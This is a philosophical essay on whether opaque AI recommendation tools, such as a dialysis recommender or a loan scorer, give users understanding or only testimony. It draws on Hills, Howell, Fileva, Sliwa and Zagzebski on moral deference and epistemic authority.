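# Whether AI systems can give understanding or only testimony

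## Knowing that a recommendation is right and understanding why

People learn most of what they know from others, through teaching, books, news reports and the word of experts. Philosophers who study knowledge call this learning from testimony, and they contrast it with understanding, which requires grasping why something is so. The difference matters more in practice as AI systems spread that recommend treatments or score loan applications without giving reasons their users can follow. Someone who accepts such a recommendation may have a true and well-founded belief but be unable to explain it or extend it to the next case. Whether an AI system can also give her understanding depends on what understanding requires beyond such a belief.

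Suppose a general doctor in a hospital is treating Mrs Brandt, who is 71 and whose kidneys have almost stopped working. The hospital has a machine-learning tool for such patients, trained on the records of earlier ones. The doctor enters Mrs Brandt's record and the screen shows "offer dialysis", with no explanation. The doctor has good reason to trust the tool, because for two years she has followed up the patients she used it for, and its recommendations have nearly always worked out. This recommendation is also right. Mrs Brandt's body is holding fluid that drugs no longer remove, she is strong enough for the treatment, and she wants the extra time even if it means three sessions a week. These facts make the decision right, and are called its correct-making features. All of them are in the record, but the doctor has not put them together.

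A week later she sees Mr Hale at a clinic that does not have the tool. His kidney results are close to Mrs Brandt's, but he is older, has a weak heart and dreads hospitals. She has to decide what to offer him.

### Testimony, deference and advice

Philosophers use "testimony" for any case in which a source says that something is so and someone offers or takes the saying as a reason to believe it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes their disagreement about what else testimony requires. On the simplest view, to testify is just to assert. C. A. J. Coady also required that the statement be evidence, that the speaker offer it as evidence and have the competence or credentials to make it, and that her hearers need evidence on some open question. Critics reply with the example of a speaker who announces that humans spontaneously combust all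 the time, to a hearer who knows he is unreliable on the subject. He provides no evidence, yet he seems to have testified.

Jennifer Lackey splits the notion in two. In one sense a speaker testifies when she reasonably intends to convey information through the content of what she communicates. In the other it is enough that the hearer reasonably takes the communication as conveying that information. The hearer's side of this split is the useful one for the dialysis case, because nobody has to settle whether software intends anything in order to describe what the doctor does. She takes the words on the screen as information about what is right for Mrs Brandt. (Even Lackey's hearer-based sense requires an act of communication, so whether the tool itself testifies remains open.)

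A hearer can respond to testimony by deferring to it. In *Moral Testimony* (2013), a survey of the debate over taking moral claims on trust, the philosopher Alison Hills describes deference as letting someone else's judgement alone form and sustain one's own. In her main example, a person wonders whether she may eat meat, asks a friend, and believes whatever the friend tells her. Hills calls testimony "pure" when it comes without supporting reasons, as when the friend says only that it is wrong to eat animals. The recommendation "Offer dialysis" is also pure testimony.

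Taking advice differs from deferring because the person who takes advice critically assesses what she hears. Even philosophers who find moral deference odd see nothing wrong with taking advice. Curtis draws the same distinction in *Moral Testimony*, an introductory essay with the same title as Hills's survey, and adds a test that many find persuasive. A colleague's word is a perfectly good reason to give for believing that it is raining, but people will want to hear more from someone who gives it as her reason for believing that eating meat is wrong.

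A recommendation given without reasons leaves the doctor little to assess. If a kidney specialist had told her to offer dialysis because the drugs had stopped working on Mrs Brandt's fluid, she could have checked whether that was true and whether it supported the conclusion. With the tool, she can only weigh the recommendation alongside what she already thinks. Some philosophers would not allow her even that. Linda Zagzebski holds that the word of an authority, meaning an expert who is better placed than the hearer, preempts the hearer's own reasons, replacing them rather than adding to them. Opponents answer, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that a person with an otherwise reliable pastor would then be justified in believing him when he says that women are inherently inferior to men. They would treat an expert's word as a very strong reason to be weighed with the others.

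Suppose the doctor had been worried about Mrs Brandt's age. If the tool counts as an authority, then under preemption her worry no longer matters once she has read the screen. On the rival view it still matters, though the tool's record may well outweigh it. The doctor can reach the right belief either way, but she does not learn about the fluid.

### Whether the doctor knows

Roughly, to know something, a person must have a true belief and good grounds for it, and the belief must not be true by luck. A pair of cases from Sanford Goldberg, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates the last condition. Wilma has long known Fred to be a reliable speaker, and he tells her that Barney has been at a conference all day. In the first case, Fred speaks from knowledge, and Wilma comes to know where Barney was. In the second, Fred acts out of character and makes the story up, but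 Barney happens to have been at the conference anyway. Wilma has done nothing wrong in believing Fred, but she does not know where Barney was, because her belief is true only by luck. Similarly, if a software fault had made the tool show "offer dialysis" for every patient that morning, the doctor's belief about Mrs Brandt would have been true, but it would not have been knowledge.

There was no such fault. The remaining question is whether the doctor's grounds are good enough, and epistemologists disagree about what that requires. Reductionists hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think the source reliable, and that these reasons must not themselves rest on further testimony. Non-reductionists hold that a hearer is entitled by default to believe what she hears unless there is reason to doubt it. The doctor meets both standards, because she followed up the earlier patients herself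 and has no reason for doubt. If she had only read the manufacturer's brochure, reductionists would have questioned whether her grounds were good enough. Gelfert (2018), in *Testimony*, notes that most philosophers in both camps regard testimony as an important source of knowledge and argue mainly about how and when people learn from it.

A decision about treatment is partly a moral decision, and according to Curtis, the most common view among philosophers is that moral testimony cannot yield moral knowledge. The usual argument is that knowing a moral claim requires understanding it, which requires access to the reasons why it is true. Hills finds this unconvincing, pointing out that a person can understand what someone means by calling a remark unkind without knowing why it was unkind. Her reply seems right, at least against this form of the argument, which confuses grasping what a claim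 means with grasping why it is true. So the doctor can know that dialysis is right for Mrs Brandt, and what the doctor lacks must be something else.

### Understanding why as a set of abilities

What she lacks is understanding why: a grasp of the reasons that make the claim true, good enough to explain it and to judge similar cases. "Grasp" is a vague word, and Hills makes it more exact by spelling it out as a set of abilities. Let *p* be the claim and *q* the reason why it is true. Someone who understands why *p* takes *p* to be true and *q* to be the reason for it, and when conditions are suitable she is able to:

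1. follow someone else's explanation of why *p*;
2. explain why *p* in her own words;
3. conclude that *p*, or that probably *p*, from the information that *q*;
4. do the same for a neighbouring case, reaching *p′* (or probably *p′*) when she learns that *q′*, where *p′* and *q′* resemble *p* and *q* without being the same;
5. give the right explanation, *q*, when she has the information that *p*;
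6. give the right explanation, *q′*, when she has the information that *p′*.

In the dialysis case, *p* is the claim that dialysis is right for Mrs Brandt, and *q* is the combination of her fluid, her strength and her wishes. The doctor has *p* from the screen but cannot supply *q*. She has a harder task at the clinic, where she must reach a conclusion about Mr Hale herself from different facts (the weak heart, the dread of hospitals). She can compare him with Mrs Brandt, but she does not know which similarities matter, and many different rules would have produced the same verdict on Mrs Brandt.

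Hills developed the account for moral claims, and she connects it with moral worth, the credit a person earns by doing the right thing for the right reasons. But nothing in the list limits it to morality. Curtis gives the example of someone who knows a physics formula but not why it has one constant rather than another, or why it uses addition rather than subtraction.

Understanding why is factive, like knowledge: nobody can understand why something is so if it is not so. But it is harder than knowledge to pass on by testimony. Hills compares it to knowing how to swim or ride a bicycle, which people can hardly learn from an explanation without practice, and she thinks the same holds for the abilities on her list. She claims that testimony *usually* fails to pass them on, which allows for degrees of success. A specialist who gives reasons with her verdict gives the doctor an explanation to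 follow, but the doctor needs more than that to judge the next patient.

Hills attributes to Philip Kitcher and Peter Lipton, among others, the view that understanding why *p* is simply knowing why *p*. She replies that someone can know why without having the abilities that understanding requires. A first-year medical student might memorise, on good authority, the sentence "dialysis is right for Mrs Brandt because drugs no longer shift her fluid". He seems to know why dialysis is right, but he could not say what would follow if the drugs worked a little, or if the heart were weak. Robert Howell objects that knowing why demands abilities too. Hills replies that perhaps it does, but it may demand fewer of them, and if it demands just as many, it becomes doubtful that testimony can pass on knowledge why. This is a good reply because it shifts the argument from the word "knowledge" to what a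 hearer can do after being told something. Even philosophers who classify know-how as a kind of knowledge of facts accept that it is hard to pass on by telling.

Another objection is that Hills's abilities to explain and infer cannot account for the importance of first-hand experience. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, a paper in the journal *Ethics*, makes this objection and defends the view that moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong. A doctor who has sat with patients through years of dialysis may well see something about Mr Hale's situation that she could not put into an argument. This is a reasonable objection about moral understanding in general, but the doctor in the example has neither the experience nor the explanation, so it does not show that she understands the recommendation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021)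 calls understanding a "protean concept", and Hills's account covers only one of its forms. The account is still useful for judging what a user gains from an AI recommendation, because one can test each ability by asking her to explain the verdict or by giving her another patient.

### Opaque to whom

The doctor cannot follow how the tool gets from Mrs Brandt's record to the words on the screen, and in that sense the tool is opaque. A system is opaque only relative to a person, however. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik 2019) starts from a definition by Paul Humphreys, a philosopher who wrote about computer simulations in science. He defines a system as opaque to a person at a given time if she does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Humphreys did not analyse the phrase further, but Zednik takes an element to be, for example, a step in the process that turns inputs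 into outputs. He counts an element as epistemically relevant if the person knows it and can cite it to explain another step or the final output.

Which elements of a system a person needs to know depends on her role. Zednik gives the example of a system that estimates the risk of a loan. A bank teller can operate it if she knows what type of value to enter for income, date of birth and home address, and which output to pass on to the back office. An engineer who has to repair or improve the system must be able to find and change the variables between input and output. The same is true in the hospital, where the nurse enters blood results, the doctor acts on the recommendation and the engineer built the tool. The software may be opaque to the doctor and much less so to the engineer.

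Machine-learning systems are less opaque to their developers, but still hardly clear. Developers choose the architecture, the learning algorithm and the data, but typically not the final values of the system's parameters. They can read those values, but the parameters interact in such complicated ways that a list of them explains little of an output. Many deep neural networks also learn representations of abstract properties that do not map neatly onto individual parameters. Taken literally, Humphreys's definition makes a system opaque to anyone who does not know even one relevant element, so "more opaque" and "less opaque" can only be shorthand for how much of the relevant knowledge a person lacks. That can change as new methods of analysis arrive. Humphreys uses a separate term, essential opacity, for cases where a person cannot get to know the relevant elements, given practical limits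 such as her time, money and computing power.

### Two questions in "why did it say that?"

A doctor who asks why an AI system made a recommendation may want to know what produced it or what makes it correct. These are easy to tell apart in human decisions. A judge might acquit an innocent defendant because she is hungry and wants to go home. The verdict would still be correct, because he is innocent.

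Suppose the engineer examines the tool and accurately reports that its output for Mrs Brandt depended mostly on two blood results and the number of times she had been in hospital that year. The doctor now knows part of how the tool produced its recommendation. But repeated hospital stays are not themselves a reason for dialysis, even if earlier patients who had them tended to have such a reason. A kidney specialist who knows nothing about the tool could read the same record and explain why dialysis is right, including how fluid and Mrs Brandt's wishes bear on the decision.

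Hills's list shows why neither answer can replace the other. The engineer's report helps the doctor understand why the tool displayed "offer dialysis", a claim for which *q* is a fact about software. At the clinic, she needs to understand a claim about patients, for which *q* is a fact about fluid, strength and what a person wants from the time he has left. Opacity concerns only the route to the output, so removing all of it could leave the doctor no better able to judge Mr Hale. The two answers can coincide when a system reaches its output through the same features that make the output correct, but that has to be checked for each system. Justifiability is a system's capacity to help answer the question about correctness, whether or not its answer matches how the output came about.

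### The feeling of understanding

So far the doctor has known that dialysis is right and been aware that she could not say why. But people don't always know whether they understand something. Grimm (2006) reports in *Is Understanding a Species of Knowledge* that Zagzebski thinks understanding differs from knowledge in that whoever understands can tell that she does. J. D. Trout, by contrast, denies that understanding is an achievement of knowledge at all and calls it a mere "subjective feeling".

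*The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) distinguishes feeling that one understands from actually understanding, and argues that people often have one without the other. It draws on psychological experiments by Frank Keil and his co-authors, which suggest that ordinary people routinely overestimate how deeply they understand things. These experiments do not strictly refute Zagzebski's claim that people who understand something are aware that they do. They show only that one cannot infer understanding from the sense of having understood. The doctor would need that inference to treat her sense of having understood as a sign that she had.

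In a variant of the case, the recommendation is wrong because the laboratory has mixed up two blood samples, and Mrs Brandt's kidneys are in fact recovering. The doctor reads "offer dialysis", notices a high potassium value in the record, remembers that dialysis removes potassium, and feels that she understands why dialysis is right. Since it isn't right, she can neither know that it is nor understand why. Yet her feeling of understanding may be no weaker than a specialist's.

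In a less dramatic version, the samples are in order and the recommendation is correct for the reasons given at the start, but the doctor still thinks the reason is Mrs Brandt's potassium, which a change of medicine would have fixed. She knows from the tool's track record that Mrs Brandt should have dialysis, but her explanation is false. Nothing that happens to Mrs Brandt is likely to correct it, because the treatment goes well and so seems to confirm it. The doctor still believes it a week later at the clinic, where she sees Mr Hale, whose potassium is also high.

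## Acting on someone's word and acting on the reasons

The doctor does the right thing when she offers Mrs Brandt dialysis because the tool recommends it. Many philosophers, known as pessimists about moral deference, think something is still missing when a person does right only because a source told her to, but they disagree about what. Some say she earns less credit for the action. Others say the fault lies in her character, or in her failure to do her share of a community's moral thinking. Optimists hold that deferring on a moral question is no worse than deferring on a factual one, if the source is reliable.

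### The argument from moral worth

Kant compared two shopkeepers who both give their customers the right change, one out of duty and the other out of self-interest. Both act rightly, but only the first one's action has moral worth. Hills adds a shopkeeper who gives the right change only because someone told him that it is the right thing to do. He may mean well, but he did not choose the action because of what makes it right. The argument against him runs:

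1. A right action has moral worth only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right.
2. Someone who does it only because a source told her that it is right does not do it for those reasons.
3. So her action, though right, lacks moral worth.

Philip Nickel defends a stronger claim in *Moral Testimony and its Authority* (2001). He argues that morality requires people to act from an understanding of moral claims, so a person who acts without it fails to meet a requirement, rather than only missing some credit. In a passage that *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* quotes, he starts from the idea that morality aims to guide action rationally, through people's recognition of what it demands. Moral considerations must therefore play a part in a good action, either while the person deliberates or earlier, in forming the states of mind that lead her to act. Nickel calls this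 the recognition requirement. A nurse can meet it by comforting a frightened patient without stopping to think, as long as moral considerations shaped the habit. The doctor who reads "offer dialysis" and obeys has not been shaped in this way by the considerations that apply to Mrs Brandt.

Critics usually target the second premise. Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagines two people who learn from their priest that lying is wrong. Bobby then tells the truth because the priest said so, and Sally tells the truth because lying is wrong. Sally's position is if anything more natural, since a person who believes something on another's word believes the thing itself and may even forget who told her. Howell concludes that she acts for the right reason. But on the accounts of moral worth that the argument relies on, doing something because one believes it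 is right is not enough. The person has to respond to the features that make it right, such as what a lie does to the person who hears it. Sally acts on the fact that lying is wrong, which is not one of those features, so Howell's example does not refute the premise for anyone who accepts such an account.

Julia Markovits raises a different objection, which Hills reports. What it is right for a person to do depends on her evidence. A doctor with good evidence that a medicine will work has good reason to prescribe it, even if it later turns out to have unexpected side effects. Her patient has good reason to take it because she told him to, and if he takes it for that reason, he seems to do the right thing for the right reason. Hills answers that Markovits cannot easily explain the difference between the doctor, who responds to what the medicine does, and the patient, who responds only to what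 the doctor says. Much of this dispute depends on what "right" means. The doctor's word can make taking the medicine sensible for the patient, but it cannot make the medicine effective. Defenders of the argument from moral worth should specify that it relies on reasons of the second kind, such as the medicine's effectiveness.

Even if both premises are true, it does not follow that anyone should avoid deferring. *In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa 2012) describes Sam, who sees a child drowning and cannot decide whether to ruin his expensive new suit. He phones a friend he trusts, who tells him to save the child, and he does. Something is plainly wrong with Sam, but it was already wrong before he called. If he had relied on his own reasoning, he would have gambled with the child's life even if he happened to reach the right answer, because he knew his friend was more likely to get it right.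 Sliwa compares him to a weak swimmer who calls to a friend to jump in. It would be strange to worry about whether the swimmer gets full credit for the rescue. She adds that asking can itself have moral worth, because a person who asks in order to get it right is resolving her uncertainty for a good reason. This seems correct. The argument from moral worth describes the best kind of action, but it gives little guidance to someone who cannot yet perform it.

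### Google Morals

Howell's own paper begins by comparing two phone apps. He uses Google Maps to find his way around New York, and he imagines a second app, Google Morals, that answers moral questions. Its user can look up whether to eat a steak instead of weighing the pleasure of eating it against the animal's suffering. Relying on Google Maps is reasonable, but relying on Google Morals seems, to Howell and many others, a bad way to live. He calls this difference the asymmetry of deference.

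The unease about such an app remains even if, as Howell grants, the app is reliable, its users know this, and moral claims are true or false whatever anyone thinks of them. Doubts about reliability therefore don't fully explain the unease. Howell supports the point with a case where dishonesty and incompetence are hardly in question. A man with amnesia who discovers that he used to believe his wife's name was Lanie should probably believe it again. But if he discovers that he used to believe abortion was wrong, it seems odd for him to adopt that belief just because he once held it.

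Howell thinks that lack of understanding is only part of the problem. He imagines Urkel, who knows moral theory thoroughly but has no moral intuitions and gets his starting points from the app. From these he can derive and explain moral conclusions at length, so he has the abilities on Hills's list. Ursula cannot explain much, but she reliably does the right thing and has the right feelings about it. Urkel seems to lack something important that Ursula has.

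Howell argues that a moral belief taken from Google Morals is not integrated with the person's character. A generous person is disposed to give, feels good about giving and has beliefs about when to give, and these support one another. A belief from Google Morals comes without the supporting dispositions, feelings and other beliefs. Someone who learns from an expert that Verdi's *Aida* is a great opera may believe it and still have no wish to hear it. Similarly, someone can learn that he should give a large part of his wealth to the needy and feel no inclination to do so, or give and resent it. He may also fail to notice that the new belief conflicts with others he holds. A belief about where a restaurant is doesn't need this support from his feelings. Howell places the fault in the person, and he accepts that people should perhaps almost always defer when finding out for themselves would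 be burdensome.

Hills doubts that testimony is what isolates a belief from a person's other moral views and feelings. A person may "just see" that stem cell research is acceptable without connecting this to any of her other moral views, and she may just see that helping the needy is right without caring very much. A belief she took on trust can fit well with the rest of what she thinks, or come to fit later. Howell could reply that by then the belief no longer rests on deference, since her own reasons and feelings now support it. That reply is fair, but it turns his conclusion into a warning against remaining dependent on a source.

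### A share in moral governance

*Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance* (Fileva 2022) also starts from personal intuitions. Most people think there is a moral difference between diverting a runaway trolley towards a person and pushing a person in front of it, but few can say why. Philosophers generally let them rely on such intuitions. If the trouble with deference were a lack of understanding, relying on one's own unexplained intuitions should be just as bad. A lack of feeling does not explain why deference seems worse either, because a person can properly judge a distant calamity to be terrible without being distraught about it. Fileva concludes that pessimists have focused too much on the individual believer.

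Her own pessimism is moderate. She claims there is a presumption against letting someone else do one's moral reasoning, though good reasons can override it, and no similar presumption for factual reasoning. Convenience is reason enough to let a friend work out the tip at a restaurant, for example, but a poor reason to let the friend decide whether a war is just.

Fileva explains both claims by how a community divides its intellectual work. People expect to get closest to the truth in physics and chemistry by leaving the questions to specialists, but in morality, at least in much of the West, they expect every competent adult to contribute arguments and intuitions. She calls this collective moral governance, and compares the duty to take part in it to the duty to take part in politics. To encourage people to do their share, the community discourages them from giving another person's authority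 as the reason for a moral belief. Two soldiers in Shakespeare's *Henry V* fight for the king but say that it is not for them to ask whether his cause is just. On Fileva's view they fail to do their share, even though they defer to him only about what to do and form no belief on his word.

Howell and Fileva disagree about how the number of users matters. Howell finds a fault in the character of a person who relies on Google Morals, and a thousand users would each have that same fault. On Fileva's account, each additional user also removes someone who might have noticed a mistake. She raises this worry about human authorities, who may be selfish or unable to take in every point of view that matters, but it applies more strongly to a single device that everyone consults.

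Fileva presents this explanation mainly as a description of existing practice, however, and she allows that many religious and traditional communities divide the work differently and encourage deference. To show that everyone *should* take part, she argues that consulting many people gives a better chance of finding the moral truth. She supports this by pointing to what can go wrong with authorities, but gives no evidence comparing the two arrangements. If Google Morals really is as reliable as Howell supposes, much of her argument no longer applies, which leaves her appeal to dignity. She quotes the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day*, who trusted his employer's judgement all his working life and concludes that he cannot even say he made his own mistakes. That is a real loss, though a patient or a borrower might reasonably care more about whether the decision was right.

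### The case for deferring

The examples that make moral deference look bad are unusual, whereas Sliwa starts from ordinary advice. A couple planning a wedding wonder whether it would be fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more. They know that the parents would happily agree, so their question is only about fairness, and they ask a friend whose judgement they trust. In another of her cases, a girl who cannot tell whether her friends are teasing or bullying a newcomer asks someone outside the group.

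Sliwa gives two reasons why such people do well to ask. Their own interests or loyalties may bias them, and knowing about a bias does not tell them how far to correct for it. The other person may also be better at drawing the relevant distinction. Learning to recognise unfair treatment may be like learning to read X-rays, where someone who has seen many can tell a sign of disease from a harmless blotch.

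Hills would call some of these cases advice rather than deference, because the hearer assesses advice for herself. Sliwa rejects this way of drawing the distinction. If the couple worry that money is distorting their judgement, reflecting further after hearing the friend's answer could let money distort it again. Factual testimony needs scrutiny too, since a patient should not simply believe a trusted doctor who recommends a spoonful of cyanide for a headache. Sliwa is right that the amount of scrutiny varies in both domains, so it is a poor way to separate moral from factual testimony.

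Sliwa then explains the suspicious examples without blaming testimony. Sam's problem is that he does not know something obvious. A woman who becomes a vegetarian on a friend's word has a different problem, because thoughtful people disagree about eating meat and another equally reliable friend might have told her the opposite. The owner of a painting whose authenticity divides the experts has the same problem if he picks one expert and believes her. Finally, some people ask only so that they can blame the adviser later, as a laboratory worker might when he asks a colleague to read the data for him. Fileva replies that pessimists also object to deference on difficult questions, where the hearer's ignorance is not shameful, and that a moral agent should at least try to work out the answer first. Sliwa's account covers many of the standard examples, but it does not show that the expectation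 Fileva describes is mistaken.

A more direct argument for deferring appeals to risk. Enoch (2014), in *A defense of moral deference*, connects deference with the question of how to act when one is unsure what is right. The argument, as the abstract of *Moral Deference* gives it, starts from a duty to minimise the risk of doing wrong, other things being equal. If a moral expert is less likely than I am to be mistaken, deferring to her reduces the risk that I wrong someone. So deferring is sometimes permissible and even admirable, and sometimes a duty. The argument is strong because the people who bear the risk are often not the ones making the decision. If a doctor is more likely than the tool to be wrong about whether to offer dialysis, she puts her patient at greater risk by insisting on working it out for herself.

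Enoch agrees that there is something "fishy" about moral deference, and traces it to emotion. People expect a moral judgement to come with an emotional response to the particular things that make an action right or wrong, not merely to its being right or wrong. He also observes that people dislike relying on any opaque evidence in moral matters, not only testimony. On this view, a reliable instrument for detecting wrongdoing would trouble people even if its readings did not count as testimony.

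The value of understanding is a reason not to settle for a bare verdict, but it is not a reason to refuse one from a reliable source. If the doctor does not yet understand why Mrs Brandt should have dialysis, learning that the treatment is right for her takes away no understanding, and knowing the conclusion may help the doctor look for the reasons that support it. If the doctor already understands, reliable confirmation leaves her reasons intact and may stop her from giving them up over a passing doubt.

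Some optimists even deny that deference is only a remedy for people's limitations. *The non-remedial value of dependence on moral testimony* argues that relying on one another's moral testimony also helps intimate relationships flourish. This gives friends and spouses a reason to trust each other, but it offers little support for trusting an AI system.

Lee, Robson and Sinclair explore a view between the two camps in *Moral Testimony as Higher-Order Evidence*, that moral testimony could justify revising a moral judgement but never forming one. On this view, another person's disagreement is evidence that something has gone wrong in one's own thinking, but it does not bear directly on the moral question. If the doctor had decided against dialysis because of Mrs Brandt's age, the tool's recommendation could justify the doctor in being less sure of that decision, but could not by itself justify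 the opposite conclusion.

Optimists and pessimists about moral deference are closer than their names suggest. Hills accepts that people with poor moral judgement may do best to find someone who can tell them what to do, just as someone who cannot stop at one glass of wine should not copy the temperate person who can. Howell and Fileva also accept many cases of deference. They and Hills still disagree with the optimists about whether justified moral deference has a drawback that justified factual deference does not.

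### Medical and credit decisions

Google Maps answers factual questions and Google Morals answers moral ones, but a recommendation to treat a patient or refuse a loan usually combines the two. Howell distinguishes three types of moral deference that help to separate them. In empirical deference, a person relies on someone else for the facts on which a moral conclusion depends. In derivative deference, she relies on someone to apply values she already holds. In foundational deference, she adopts a value she did not have. Howell finds the first type unproblematic, the second somewhat troubling and the third the worst. All three can occur in clinics and banks.

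| Type of deference | Treating Mr Hale | Deciding on a loan |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical | How likely is his heart to fail during dialysis? | How likely is the applicant to default? |
| Derivative | Given that the doctor wants to respect his wishes, do they tell against treatment? | Given that the bank wants to avoid ruining borrowers, is this loan too large? |
| Foundational | Should dread of treatment count against a longer life at all? | Is it fair to refuse someone because of how her neighbours repaid? |

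A verdict that looks factual can depend on a value judgment. Suppose a bank gains £300 if a borrower repays a loan and loses £2,700 if she defaults. If *p* is the probability of default, the bank's expected gain is 300(1 − *p*) − 2,700*p*, or 300 − 3,000*p*, which is positive only when *p* is below 10%. An applicant with a 12% risk would cost the bank £60 on average, so a bank that cares only about profit declines her. A second bank thinks it worth £100 to give people without a credit history their first chance. It lends whenever *p* is below about 13.3%, so it accepts her. The two banks agree on every fact about the applicant. A loan officer who sees only "decline" defers to both the prediction and the bank's priorities, and cannot tell how much each contributed.

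If the screen showed "12% risk of default" instead, she could take the number on trust and decide for herself, or ask her manager, what risk is acceptable. In the clinic, the most important values are Mr Hale's, and the doctor can learn them by asking him. If she believes what he tells her about his dread of hospitals, she is relying on a good source in the ordinary way. She still has to decide how much that dread should weigh against extra months of life, and a prediction of survival doesn't settle that.

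The asymmetry is also weaker inside a profession, because factual deference has drawbacks there too. Howell imagines a surgeon who walks in with a medical textbook. Even if he uses it flawlessly, his patient will not think him much of a surgeon. A doctor who must constantly enter symptoms into a computer may get good results, but she is not using the skill people go to doctors for. Howell still regards moral deference as worse, because virtue, unlike skill, requires particular feelings or commitments. But for someone choosing between doctors, the lack of skill may matter just as much.

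Fileva gives a related example. A journal asks two reviewers to judge a manuscript, and one of them knows that the other is better qualified. Adopting the other's verdict might well make her own more accurate, but it would generally be inappropriate, because the journal asked for her judgement. A hospital that has a doctor check the tool's recommendations is likewise asking for her judgement, and it doesn't get a second opinion if she approves each one because the tool is usually right.

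## Zagzebski on moral beliefs taken without their rationale

In *Epistemic Authority*, Zagzebski (2012) argues that people who reflect carefully on their beliefs are committed to taking some of them, including moral ones, on authority. She adds in chapter 8 that nobody can gain moral understanding this way. A person can therefore be justified in holding a moral belief and still lack its rationale, the wider set of reasons and principles from which it follows.

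### From self-trust to authority

The argument for authority starts from the fact that a person must rely on some of her own faculties to check any of them, as when she tests a memory against what she sees or a perception against what other people tell her. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, a summary of her book with replies to critics, Zagzebski (2014) concludes that trust in oneself is both inescapable and rational. The best anyone can do is use her faculties as well as she can to get the truth, which Zagzebski (2017), in *Trust in Others and Self-Trust*, calls epistemic conscientiousness. Other people have similar faculties, so if a person trusts her own, consistency commits her to some trust in theirs. Another person's belief therefore always gives her some reason to share it, though other considerations may easily outweigh that reason.

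Some of these people are better placed than she is to get the truth about a given subject. In those cases, the conscientious thing to do is "to let the other person stand in for me", as the book puts it in a passage quoted in McMyler's *Epistemic Authority, Preemption, and Normative Power*.

Baril, in a review also titled *Epistemic Authority*, doubts the step from self-trust to trust in others. Zagzebski defends self-trust on the ground that it removes conflict among a person's mental states. Suppose someone promises Ann a cupcake if she trusts her own judgement. This gives Ann a reason to trust herself but no reason to trust Joe, however similar his faculties are to hers. Zagzebski could answer that harmony among mental states, unlike the cupcake, is connected with truth. On her account, it is the only test anyone has of whether her beliefs fit the world, because nobody can step outside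 her own mind and compare the two. Baril could still ask why a test that Ann runs on her own beliefs should give her any evidence about Joe's.

### Preemption and the two conditions for authority

Suppose the doctor wonders whether to tell Mr Hale's daughter how ill he is. She asks the hospital's ethics adviser, whose judgement has been good in the past, and the adviser says only that it would be wrong to tell the daughter before asking Mr Hale.

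Zagzebski takes her account of what should happen next from Joseph Raz, who wrote about political authority. If the adviser is an authority for the doctor, the adviser's belief preempts the doctor's own reasons on this question. But Zagzebski says that preempted reasons still count on questions outside the authority's scope, so the doctor's belief that the daughter is frightened can still guide how she speaks to her.

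The doctor is justified in treating the adviser as an authority if she conscientiously judges that one of two conditions holds:

- she is more likely to form a true belief and avoid a false one by believing what the adviser believes than by trying to work it out herself;
- she is more likely to form a belief that will survive her own conscientious reflection by believing what the adviser believes than by trying to work it out herself.

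The first condition is easiest to apply where later events show who was right, as when a patient improves on a drug. What happens to the daughter will not show as clearly whether the doctor should have told her. On moral questions, we therefore probably have to rely more on the second condition.

Jennifer Lackey objects that someone raised among white supremacists may conscientiously judge that their leaders' beliefs will best survive her own reflection. Jäger (2022), in a survey also called *Epistemic Authority*, replies that this problem arises only if believing someone to be an authority is enough to make him one. If an authority must in fact be better placed to get the truth, the leaders do not qualify. But Jäger admits that this doesn't help the person who has to choose whom to trust. Zagzebski says that such prejudices make it more important to trust people outside one's community,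 since outsiders are most likely to notice them. This is sensible advice, but a community of this kind will have taught its members to distrust outsiders.

Zagzebski uses Raz's argument about following a financial expert to explain why an authority's belief should replace the hearer's reasons, rather than just be given a lot of weight. To illustrate, suppose an expert answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, a novice working alone answers 70 correctly, and their mistakes are independent. They will agree on about 66 questions and be right about 63 of those. On the other 34, the expert is right 27 times and the novice 7 times. A novice who always follows the expert gets 90 right. If she sides with herself in half of the disagreements, she gets only 63 + 13.5 + 3.5 = 80 right.

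The calculation assumes that she cannot tell in which disagreements she is right. If she can, continuing to weigh her own reasons may take her above 90. Much of the dispute over preemption depends on how often a novice can tell this.

### The argument about the rationale

Zagzebski's account of authority helps explain why a moral belief taken on authority comes without its rationale. One example is the belief that it would be wrong to tell the daughter first.

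1. A person can be justified in taking *p* on authority, just as she can with a non-moral belief. *(Her text.)*
2. Her reason for believing *p* is then that the authority believes it, and this replaces her other reasons. *(Her text.)*
3. That reason does not depend on the content of *p*. If the authority had believed the opposite, she would have had the same reason to believe the opposite. *(Her text, as Baril reports it.)*
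4. The rationale of *p* does depend on its content, because *p* follows from it and the opposite does not. *(Reconstruction.)*
5. So someone who has only the authority's word for *p* does not have its rationale. *(Reconstruction.)*
6. Moral understanding requires grasping the rationale. *(Reconstruction.)*
7. So nobody can attain moral understanding through the testimony of authorities. *(Her text.)*
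8. The rationale is what would support judgements about related cases. *(Reconstruction.)*
9. So a moral belief taken on authority does not by itself support such judgements. *(Reconstruction.)*

In her summary, Zagzebski states the conclusion about moral understanding in one sentence, without arguing for it. The reconstruction bases it on what she says about authority in general, and adds the point about related cases. For instance, the doctor now knows not to tell Mr Hale's daughter before asking him, but she can't work out from the adviser's verdict whether the same applies to his wife, who will have to help with his treatment at home.

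The argument is weakest at the move to step 7. Authorities often give reasons along with their verdicts. The adviser might have said that it is for Mr Hale to decide who knows about his illness. If the doctor accepts this too only because the adviser said so, she just has a second belief on authority. But if she sees the point once the adviser states it, she no longer depends on the adviser for it. So the argument shows that accepting something on authority is different from understanding it, but not that nobody can come to understand something through an authority's explanation.

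Steps 2 to 5 would apply equally to a belief about engines or birds. Croce's *Expert-Oriented Abilities vs. Novice-Oriented Abilities* lists Zagzebski among philosophers who think that testimony can at best prepare the ground for understanding of any kind. If moral beliefs are special, it may be because of the role of emotion in them, which Zagzebski's chapter discusses before understanding.

### Emotion and moral belief

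In *Emotion and Moral Judgment*, Zagzebski (2003) describes an emotion as a way of perceiving something. To pity a man left on a trolley in a hospital corridor is to see him as pitiful, and seeing him that way is inseparable from the feeling. Someone who only hears about him from a colleague can believe that he is pitiful without seeing him as pitiful.

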